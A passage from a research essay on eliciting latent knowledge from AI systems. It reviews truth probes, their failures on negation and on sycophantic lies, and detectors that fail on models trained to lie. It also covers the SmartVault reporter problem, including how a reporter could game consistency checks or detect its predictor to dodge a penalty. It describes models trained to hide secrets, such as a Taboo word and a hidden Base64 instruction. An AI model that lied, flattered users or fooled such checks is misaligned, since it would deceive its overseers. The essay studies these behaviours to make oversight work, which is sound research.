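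Williams proposes an experiment to find out which structure a model relies on. Researchers would change the activations at a given layer to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and separately to fit the most common pairings of names. The two probably differ for Australia and Nigeria, which writers may mention more often with Sydney and Lagos than with Canberra and Abuja. The researchers would measure success by how probable the output is for a model trained only on prediction, and by whether it is true for a model trained on ratings. If the first change improves success more than the second, the model relies on the real relation at that layer.

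A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues came close to this. They pushed two models' activations for a city away from what a probe associated with its true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations toward those coordinates helped a little. This is evidence that the models use something that varies with location. But Chen and colleagues didn't test a rival structure based on word patterns, and Williams objects that they scored the answers on whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict.

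### Searching without labels

One way to keep people's opinions out of a probe is to train it without their labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and they thought few features inside a model other than truth would meet this requirement.

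The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$, which answers "Yes", and $x^-$, which answers "No". It collects the model's activations for both, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then trains a linear probe $p$, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

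$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could answer 0.5 every time.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They excluded one model from the averages because it had trained on most of those sets. For the other five, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe seemed to find correct answers in the activations even when the model had stopped giving them.

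### Sixteen consistent answers

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the requirement is much less special than it looks. Let $h$ be *any* rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and take the probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two terms of the loss are then

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

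The second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. No probe can have a lower loss, even if the rule has nothing to do with truth.

Here are three such rules for four questions, asked just after Poland has quietly moved its capital.

| Question | Truth | Common opinion | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is Warsaw the capital of Poland? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
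| Is Kraków the capital of Poland? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that follows common opinion gives 1 to the "Yes" statement about Warsaw and 0 to the "No" statement, so its loss is $[1-(1-0)]^2 + \min\{1,0\}^2 = 0$. A probe that follows the truth gives 0 and 1, and its loss is $[0-(1-1)]^2 + \min\{0,1\}^2 = 0$. The loss is also zero on every other row, so all three columns have a total loss of zero, as do the other 13 of the $2^4 = 16$ ways to answer the four questions. A probe that gave every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.1 would have a higher loss, 0.01 per question, because the second term penalises intermediate probabilities.

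The proof shows that these rules exist but doesn't show that a linear probe can compute them, although one usually can with four questions and thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the averages prevents the probe from answering all "yes" or all "no". Unless the eight activations are linearly dependent in some other way, a linear probe can approximate any of the remaining 14 patterns arbitrarily closely. With more questions, the pattern it finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

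Farquhar and colleagues showed that probes trained without labels can easily pick up something other than what they are meant to find. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes then did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of the consistency probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. They note that these probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

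That explanation doesn't work for another of their experiments, in which Alice's opinion never appeared in the final question. In the prompt, she dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies. Almost half of the consistency probes reproduced her wrong answers for companies but classified texts on other topics correctly. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

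The consistency requirement may not explain the method's successes. A simpler method ignores consistency and looks for the direction of greatest variation, yet the two methods' probes agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes, the consistency-based method subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference between the two statements, then implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

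For structuralists, the problem is that negation is only one relation, and a correspondence that preserves only one relation fits far too many things. The obvious remedy is to require the probe to preserve more relations. Suppose it must also respect the fact that Poland has only one capital. This excludes the coin flips in the table, which gave "yes" for both cities. It doesn't exclude truth or common opinion, because people who think the capital is Warsaw also think it isn't Kraków.

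Further requirements would run into the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to have features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because such features help predict what those people write. Any reasonably consistent set of beliefs will pass a consistency test, so coherence, one of the four standards for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed, can rule out random labels much more easily than it can rule out someone else's opinion.

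### Probes that fail on "not"

Probes trained on labelled statements avoid some of these problems, since random words don't predict the labels, but many other properties do. In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained such probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B for simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. On scientific facts, which weren't in the training data, a probe on the last layer was right 82.6 percent of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8 percent, worse than guessing.

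When they added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 52.6 percent on the last layer and 60.1 percent on the best of the three layers they tried. Contrast-consistent search did no better on the same kinds of statement, scoring between 50 and 57 percent. On the last layer, it gave statements without a negation an average score of 0.968 and statements with one an average of 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

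Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the labels as well as truth does, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Better data can exclude some of them, but people can label only statements whose truth they know, and for those statements truth and accepted opinion nearly always coincide. Consistency doesn't help here either. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ it might have,

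$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1,$$

so "true and commonly believed" has probabilities that add up just as neatly as those of "true".

Later work has weakened the objection from negation. *Truth is Universal*, a reply to it, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95 percent accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe's success on negated facts depends on its layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 were wrong almost every time, but those from the middle layers worked well. Levinstein and Herrmann had probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, which may partly explain why their probes failed.

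A probe's success on new statements is still hard to interpret unless we know how well it could have done from wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured this for truth directions that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. A direction found from comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on statements about what Spanish words mean, while a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49, which is good evidence that the direction captures something more general than wording. But when the training statements all said that one number was larger than another and the test statements all said "smaller", the wording classifier got everything wrong. The direction from a 13-billion-parameter model did almost as badly, scoring 0.07, and the one from a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

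### A model that errs for Bob

Researchers can train a model to make particular mistakes, then check whether a probe follows the truth or the model's answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" is. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 22 + 59 = 81 and accepts 22 + 59 = 91. The researchers trained eight language models on each of 12 such tasks, for a total of 96.

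The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe that follows the truth and one that follows the output fit the training data equally well. Bob's prompts distinguish the two. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer when the model gave Bob's, but in later layers they sometimes followed the output instead. The choice of layer therefore helped determine which of the two a probe followed, since the training labels were consistent with both.

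A probe's score is how often it ranks a random correct statement above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, the best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe closed about three quarters of the gap between them. When the training questions included hard ones, the best method closed 89 percent of the gap.

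Contrast-consistent search rarely followed the model's output, but it closed only 54 percent of the gap in the hardest test. When Mallen and colleagues used it without labels on all the questions, as its inventors intended, it closed 15 percent.

These results are encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge, because a model kept representing the right answer while it gave a wrong one. But the experiment separates the truth only from an error the model makes on cue. In Alice's prompts, the model learned from answers that researchers consider correct, so a probe for "what informed people would say" would have done just as well as a probe for truth.

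### Where a truth direction could come from

Tracking truth, or something close to it, can help a model predict text in at least one way. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that false statements tend to occur together, so detecting one helps to predict the next. In a set of news articles whose events were labelled for factuality, about 2.1 percent of the events were marked certainly false. If these were scattered at random, both events would be false in 0.044 percent of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice that.

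They built a small artificial language to see whether this is enough to produce a truth direction. Each example names a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and there are 100 attributes. A network that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of

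$$0.8 + \frac{0.2}{100} = 0.802.$$

The network can do better if it checks the first pair against what it has memorised. It should then raise this probability to about 0.998 after a correct first attribute and lower it to 0.01 after a wrong one.

Single-layer transformers learned to do this. They first memorised which attribute goes with which subject. More slowly, they developed a direction that separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, and they used it to adjust the confidence of their predictions of the second attribute. The direction meets the used-information view's main condition because it carries information that lowers the loss.

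But the direction carries information about whether a pair matches the training data. In this language, the "true" attribute is by definition the one that occurs most often with its subject. If a fact changed and the text didn't, the direction would be the same, so it would mark "Kraków" as false even after Poland moved its capital there. The experiment shows that a network can have a direction that separates true from false statements, works across subjects and affects its predictions, without anything in the network that distinguishes the world from what most of the text says. It doesn't show that truth directions in large models arise only this way.

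### The user's opinion

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing truth against one person's opinion. They first asked language models science and mathematics questions to get their unprompted answers, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie and compared these cases with ones where the model kept its original answer.

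They also trained probes on five other kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and moral judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, but the same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, close to guessing. A probe for ordinary truth is therefore a poor way to detect that a model has adopted someone else's view, which is the case where an overseer would most want to use it.

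A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction that narrower training had failed to find. But in one of their datasets, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a false statement does what the user asked and a *true* one counts as a lie. To score well there, a probe has to rate false statements as honest. The general direction therefore can't simply represent whether a statement is true. It may be closer to whether the model is giving the kind of answer the situation calls for.

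The model may also make little use of the general truth direction. Shifting the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse. A direction that a probe can read but the model doesn't use would fail the test of causal sensitivity.

Later training also changed how the models represented these cases. Probes for the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in Llama models trained only on prediction, but 0.62 in the corresponding 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B one. This fits Williams's view that the stages of training matter, though a change in how activations are arranged doesn't establish what they represent.

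Probes also have trouble with models that have been trained to lie, rather than just prompted to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and used the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. On ordinary models only prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate. A detector that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs showed up there.

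### Separating three answers

In nearly all of these experiments, the correct answer is also the one found in textbooks and the one the researchers believe. Even in the sycophancy test, only the user's opinion differs. To find out what an internal structure represents, researchers need cases in which the truth, common opinion and the rater's opinion all differ.

A single yes-or-no question can't distinguish all three, because at least two of them must give the same answer. A set of questions can, if each of the three sometimes differs from the other two. The table shows how different probes would answer.

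| What the probe follows | Only the truth is "yes" | Only common opinion is "yes" | Only the rater says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | yes | no | no |
| Common opinion | no | yes | no |
| The rater's opinion | no | no | yes |
| True or commonly believed | yes | yes | no |
| True and commonly believed | no | no | no |

These three cases separate the simple properties but not all combinations of them. For example, "true and commonly believed" gives the same answers here as "true and accepted by the rater". To tell every combination apart, researchers would need questions covering all eight ways a claim can be true or false, commonly believed or not, and accepted by the rater or not.

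The model must also have some way of finding out the truth, which rules out facts that changed after training. Researchers could instead invent a country and write a large body of text about it. Most articles would name one city as the capital, but train timetables, court records and delivery logs would make sense only if the capital were a second city. The researchers could then tell the raters that the capital is a third city. Three copies of the model would train on the text. One would get no further training, another would also train on the raters' preferences, and the last would train on deliveries that succeed only if they reach the government in the actual capital.

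The third copy would test the argument about checkable tasks. If the argument holds beyond the task itself, learning to deliver parcels should also change which city the model names when asked for the capital. If the deliveries improved but the answer stayed the same, the check would have given the model a structure for making deliveries without changing what its other states are about.

The copy trained only on text may be the most informative. It would presumably name the city in the articles as the capital, because that is the most likely continuation. Researchers could then try Williams's experiment on its middle layers, changing the relations among the activations to fit first the real capital and then the one in the articles. If fitting the real capital improved the model's predictions of timetables, the model would be using the truth about the country to predict some of the text while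 repeating the common mistake when asked.

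## Whether the network's categories can be translated into human ones

In the invented country example, the articles contain the word "capital", so a model trained on them has a word for what the researchers want to ask about. A predictor trained on camera footage gets no such word from its data. It might represent the vault itself, rather than what people say about it, and still have no state that stands for a diamond. This is an ontology mismatch, and Christiano and colleagues focus mostly on it.

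The translation problem arises from a proposal for labelling hard scenes, in which people would adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage and then use it to say what happened. This works if the new model adds to the old one, for example by explaining how transistors behave while leaving diamonds and robbers as they were. But the best model might not include diamonds or robbers, and then people who adopted it couldn't say what the labels should be.

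### Atoms, ideas and bad air

The usual example of a mismatch between human and AI categories is a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't expect it to happen. The AI's categories could also be more abstract than the person's, as when an AI predicts the distant future from principles about how ideas spread and never represents what any individual believes. In both cases the two levels are cleanly related, since objects consist of atoms and societies consist of people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which a person wouldn't recognise the network's states as abstractions at all.

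Their example of a flawed human concept is miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. Suppose the AI represents viruses, its overseers believe in miasma, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If the overseers ask whether there was miasma at the party, the AI should say yes, because something real causes the pattern of illness they use the word to explain. If a poisoner had targeted the guests instead, the AI should say no, although the overseers might well think the answer was yes.

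Even so, Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a method just because it gets miasma wrong, since the concept is too poor to support clear statements. They aim only at *narrow elicitation*, which covers questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. If someone replaces a chair bit by bit within a minute, it is unclear whether it is still the same chair. But the claim that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it is clearly false, and they want a reporter to avoid falsehoods of that kind.

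"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that getting answers to only clear questions may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can settle the harder questions later. And if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. But restricting the questions doesn't make the predictor's states any clearer. The answer to a simple question like "Is the diamond in the vault?" might still depend on thousands of states, none of which is about diamonds.

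### Predicting and translating in either order

We can treat the direct translator as a map between two models that preserves their structure. Let $g$ be a function that takes each state $s$ of the predictor to a state of the human's model. For each event $a$, let $P_a(s)$ be the predictor's next state and let $Q_a(h)$ be what the human expects to follow from $h$. The map preserves structure if, for every state and event,

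$$g(P_a(s)) = Q_a(g(s)).$$

Prediction comes before translation on the left side and after it on the right. This is a structural correspondence for the relation "event $a$ leads from this state to that one", loosened to let many predictor states share one human counterpart.

We can illustrate this by shrinking the example from Christiano and colleagues to nine positions. Positions 1 to 4 are in the vault, 5 to 8 are elsewhere in the country, and 9 is abroad. The owner has a single variable for the diamond, with the values "vault", "pack" and "abroad". The predictor records the positions of the diamond and the robber's pack, and the diamond is in the pack whenever the two share a position. The translator outputs "abroad" if the diamond is at 9, "pack" if the diamond and the pack share any other position, and "vault" if the diamond is at 1 to 4 without the pack.

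The two events are "take", in which the robber brings his pack to the diamond, and "fly", in which the pack and anything in it go to position 9. Under the owner's own rules, taking moves the diamond from the vault to the pack, flying moves it from the pack to abroad, and nothing else changes.

| Event | Predictor's positions (diamond, pack) | Predict, then translate | Translate, then predict |
|---|---|---|---|
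| Start | 2, 4 | vault | vault |
| Take | 2, 2 | pack | pack |
| Fly | 9, 9 | abroad | abroad |

The two orders give the same result here and from every other starting point the translator covers. It doesn't cover a diamond lying alone in the street, a state for which the owner's model has no value. She would have to add one, so even this small translation can require changing the human's model.

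Suppose researchers have sorted the predictor's states into the right three groups but don't know which answer each group stands for. They can work this out from structure, without any labels. There are six ways to assign the three answers, and "take" alone rules out five of them. In the predictor, "take" moves states from one group to a second and leaves states in the second and third groups where they are. In the owner's rules, only "vault" changes when someone takes the diamond, so the group whose states move must be "vault", and the group they move to must be the answer that "vault" changes to.

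However, a translator that always answers "abroad" also meets the condition, because neither event brings a diamond home. A few labelled scenes would exclude it. The harder problem is that researchers don't know the three groups in advance, so they have to search for the whole map among the vast number that a real network allows.

### Translation gets longer

One way to narrow the search is to prefer simple reporters. A human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, whereas a direct translator only has to specify how the predictor encodes each human concept. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing complexity, but found that this fails when the predictor is large enough, because the translator has to account for the differences between the predictor's model and the human's. Those differences can grow with the predictor, while the human simulator's size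 depends only on the human's model.

How the translator grows depends on what the predictor adds. A vault 10 metres on each side has a billion positions at a resolution of one centimetre and a trillion at one millimetre. Searching for a diamond at the finer resolution takes 1,000 times as long, but the instruction to search doesn't get longer. If the predictor instead stops recording "diamond" and records atoms, the translator also needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. If it records fields, the translator needs another rule for what counts as an atom. Christiano and colleagues grant that physics can't supply such layers indefinitely, though other kinds of mismatch might.

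"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a penalty on computing time as more promising. The predictor has already inferred much of what happened, and the translator can reuse those inferences, while the human simulator has to infer everything again from the footage. But the penalty favours the translator only if the training scenes require hard enough inferences, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

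Developers could impose a third penalty, which should appeal to structuralists, on reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator depends on details of one particular predictor, and might check, for example, whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that encodes those in the same way. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. It would then be sensitive to the predictor's structure without using that structure to find the diamond.

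### Maps that do the work themselves

Interpretability researchers already use a version of the condition above, called *causal abstraction*. They propose an algorithm that a network might implement, then look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If the map is right, changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network should give the same output.

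Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under five assumptions, this condition rules nothing out if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm then fits any network. It must be possible to list the inputs, even if the list is infinite. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart, and for each possible output, every layer must have an activation that produces it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must perform the task correctly.

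The five-cell look-up network shows how this can happen. Each of its codes identifies a whole sequence of actions, so a complicated map can compute the diamond's location from the code by tracing those actions. To "move" the diamond to cell 4, the map replaces the code with that of any stored sequence that leaves the diamond there, and the network then draws the diamond in cell 4. The intervention succeeds even though only the map represents the row of cells.

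Sutter and colleagues used a task in which one of two people named in a sentence gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, for the order in which the names occur. Flexible maps fitted this algorithm even to language models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task. They also fitted it perfectly to untrained models with random weights.

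Linear maps gave more sensible results. In a model with 410 million parameters, they fitted the algorithm better as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly from the start. But some concepts may not be linear, so a researcher may miss them if she allows only linear maps, yet may find whatever she is looking for if she allows any map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

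Another of their results suggests a partial remedy. The flexible maps did well on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names that had not occurred in training. A translator for the SmartVault should therefore be required to work on *kinds* of scene that were not used to fit it, and the same fitting procedure should fail on a random network. These tests would expose maps like the one for the look-up network, but they would not be enough to expose a human simulator, which can be simple, work on new scenes and need a well-trained predictor to supply the footage.

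### When the owner's expectations are wrong

In the nine-position example, the owner knew what "take" and "fly" do. In a hard scene, the event is a plan made up of a long list of settings for machinery she doesn't understand. Suppose one such plan makes the camera replay old footage and lets the robber take the diamond. Nothing in the plan looks like a theft to her, so she expects the diamond to stay in the vault.

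The direct translator now fails the test. If we predict and then translate, we get "pack", but if we translate and then apply the owner's expectations, we get "vault". The human simulator passes because it answers "vault" before and after. Because the owner is mistaken, choosing the map that best fits human expectations would select the wrong reporter.

One could translate events as well as states, so that the plan becomes "replay the footage, then take the diamond". The direct translator then passes again. But the human simulator can be paired with a different translation, in which the plan becomes "nothing much happens", and that pair is just as consistent.

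Other events can distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose someone repairs the camera and it then shows an empty pedestal. The owner is confident that repairing a camera doesn't move a diamond, so the reporter's answer should stay the same. The direct translator answers "pack" before and after the repair, while the human simulator switches from "vault" to "stolen". Christiano and colleagues propose checks of this kind, which compare a reporter's answers across similar cases, some with obvious tampering and some with hidden tampering.

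They also describe how a reporter could defeat these checks. It could give whichever answers look most consistent under every check people can apply, rather than the answers a person would believe. For example, if the thief leaves a good fake on the pedestal, repairing the camera doesn't reveal the theft. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, but call their argument far from watertight because the strategy may take more computation than answering honestly.

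I think not all human expectations should count equally. Rules that people have good reason to trust, such as that cameras don't move diamonds, can help identify the right translator. Forecasts about plans that nobody understands should not count at all, however confident the forecaster is.

### Concepts that any good model would share

Optimists think the search is easier than it looks because the world favours certain concepts. John Wentworth, who has developed this idea under the name *natural abstractions*, expects very different minds in the same environment to arrive at many of the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when this must happen.

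They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

The first condition, mediation, requires that $\Lambda$ account for everything the observations have in common. The second, redundancy, requires that either observation be enough to determine $\Lambda$. For example, we can determine the temperature of a gas from any sizeable portion of it, and once we know the temperature, the details of one portion don't help us predict those of a distant one.

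If one agent's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, it is a function of *any* hidden variable that the other agent could use to explain the link between the observations. This is because both observations contain $\Lambda$, so any variable that explains their link must contain it too. No other variable is guaranteed to translate, because the second agent could always use the observation $X_1$ itself as its hidden variable, and then only what $X_1$ determines would translate. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

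If "diamond" is a natural latent, a predictor with completely unfamiliar variables must still contain the information that the word expresses. This addresses the fear that a predictor could have any categories at all. But Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist, and the guarantee doesn't limit how complicated a function is needed to recover that information from the predictor's variables.

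A further difficulty is that, in the SmartVault, the appearance of a diamond on the sensors can fit the definition of a natural latent better than the diamond's presence does. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate each indicate either "diamond" or "no diamond", and the diamond is in the vault on half of all days. On one day in 1,000, a thief has taken it and fooled both sensors, and on every other day both are right. Either sensor reduces the uncertainty about the diamond from one bit to about 0.01 bits, so the diamond's presence is nearly a natural latent, but its appearance meets both conditions exactly. The theorem ensures that presence and appearance nearly determine each other, but they still differ on the days when a thief has fooled the sensors.

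Observations that the thief didn't reach, such as a jeweller's accounts, would distinguish the two, but using them amounts to adding more sensors. The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions, at least about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but the predictor is useful because it forecasts better than its owner. One reader of *Natural Latents* commented that a version for approximate agreement would be very powerful, since it could cover cases where one agent is much smarter than the other.

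*Why Care About Natural Latents?* similarly argues that to pursue human goals, an AI has to connect them to its own model of the world, not merely keep track of "quoted human concepts". A human simulator has only these quoted concepts.

### Whether networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) offers evidence that networks come to share a way of representing things. It argues that networks with different designs and training, including some that learn from images and others from text, increasingly represent the same items as similar to each other. It attributes this to pictures and words both being projections of one reality, which better networks model more closely. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses two other possible causes. Training may favour simple structures, and fewer representations can serve many tasks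 than one.

Work from 2026 has made the claim more precise but less secure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that vision and language models agree robustly on relations among items, across the whole arrangement as well as among near neighbours. This agreement generally grew with the models' capacity, but it was much weaker when the measure also required distances to match. The finding is encouraging for a structural account, because a correspondence needs matching relations, not identical coordinates.

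According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent agreement may be spurious. It cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) as a technical challenge to the hypothesis, and suggests that larger models may offer more room for chance correlations. It also objects that similarity between two networks doesn't determine what either represents, and calls for task-based tests. That objection seems right to me, since two human simulators would also resemble each other.

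Most of this evidence concerns still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in networks that predict the effects of actions, such as the SmartVault's predictor. Networks that learn from human photographs and writing might agree with one another, and with us, because people selected their training data.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

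AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. So people and a network can arrive at similar concepts without sharing any data, at least in a domain with fixed rules and a clear goal.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people *lack*. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games, and found that AlphaZero's produced a wider variety of activations in two late layers, 19 and 23. They then searched those layers for directions that could explain its plans. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so each search yields a preferred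 line of play and several worse ones. For activations $z_t^+$ along the preferred line and $z_{t,j}^-$ along a worse line that branches off at move $j$, they looked for the sparsest direction $v$ that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j.$$

They kept a direction only if positions that illustrated it helped another network learn to play similar positions, and if the direction contained information missing from human games. In one example, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

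Four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried new ones. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier results, so some of the gain could come from practice with the format. The result is still evidence that experts can learn a concept that researchers first found as a direction in a network.

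Schut and colleagues searched only for linear directions and discarded those they couldn't teach, so their result isn't evidence that people could acquire most of a network's concepts. They also found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters learned from examples, which extended their own categories rather than translating the network's concepts into categories they already had. Narrow elicitation needs that translation, though teaching by example could help where a human concept is as poor as miasma.

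A different chess network gave less encouraging results. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The best probes were about 80 to 85 percent accurate in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. When the researchers trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on games with shuffled starting positions, accuracy at detecting well-placed knights fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent.

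Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes more alien as it gets closer to a move, but their results allow a milder reading. Early layers are close to the raw board, so the probe, rather than the network, may be recognising the concept. Late layers may drop a concept once the network has used it. Probes alone can't show whether human concepts fade because the network switches to alien ones or because it no longer needs them.

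### An experiment with a simulated vault

In a simulated vault, researchers would always know where the diamond was, even when the cameras were wrong. They could train predictors of increasing size on sensor readings, with no human text, and fit translators to ordinary scenes. They would then test the translators on kinds of theft that were left out of the fitting and would fool a person watching the footage.

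A successful translator must give the diamond's true location in these scenes. It must also pass the test of order under intervention. If researchers use it to change the diamond's location in the predictor's state, the predictor's later forecasts should be correct for the new location. The procedure used to fit the translator should fail on an untrained network.

It would be most informative to measure how complex the simplest successful translator is for each size of predictor. If its complexity levelled off as predictors grew, diamonds would be the sort of natural concept Wentworth expects, and a preference for simple reporters might favour honest ones. If the translator kept growing more complex until it surpassed a human simulator, the counterexample from Christiano and colleagues would apply to real networks, not only possible ones.

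Every translator might fail even if the predictor forecast the footage perfectly. Researchers could then add a step to the end of each plan that restored the camera's view of the room. If the predictor correctly forecast an empty pedestal, it would be able to work out that the diamond was gone, and the translation would be at fault. If it forecast a diamond instead, it would have had no knowledge of the loss to translate.

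## Whether what a network represents can be reported accurately

A predictor could have a state that represents the stolen diamond and use it in every forecast, but its owner would still see only a list of numbers. On the used-information and structural views, using such a state can be enough for knowledge. Eliciting that knowledge also requires a reporter that accurately describes in words what the state represents. Language models already have words for most of what people want to ask, and researchers have begun to build and test reporters for them.

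### Models trained to keep a secret

Testing a reporter requires a model whose hidden knowledge the researchers can check. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary language models to use a fact without disclosing it. Their Taboo model gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never says it. Their user-gender model gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A third model receives an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and follows it without revealing it.

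On tasks that required the secret, each model did about as well as the original model with the secret in its prompt. The three models therefore closely fit the definition of latent knowledge.

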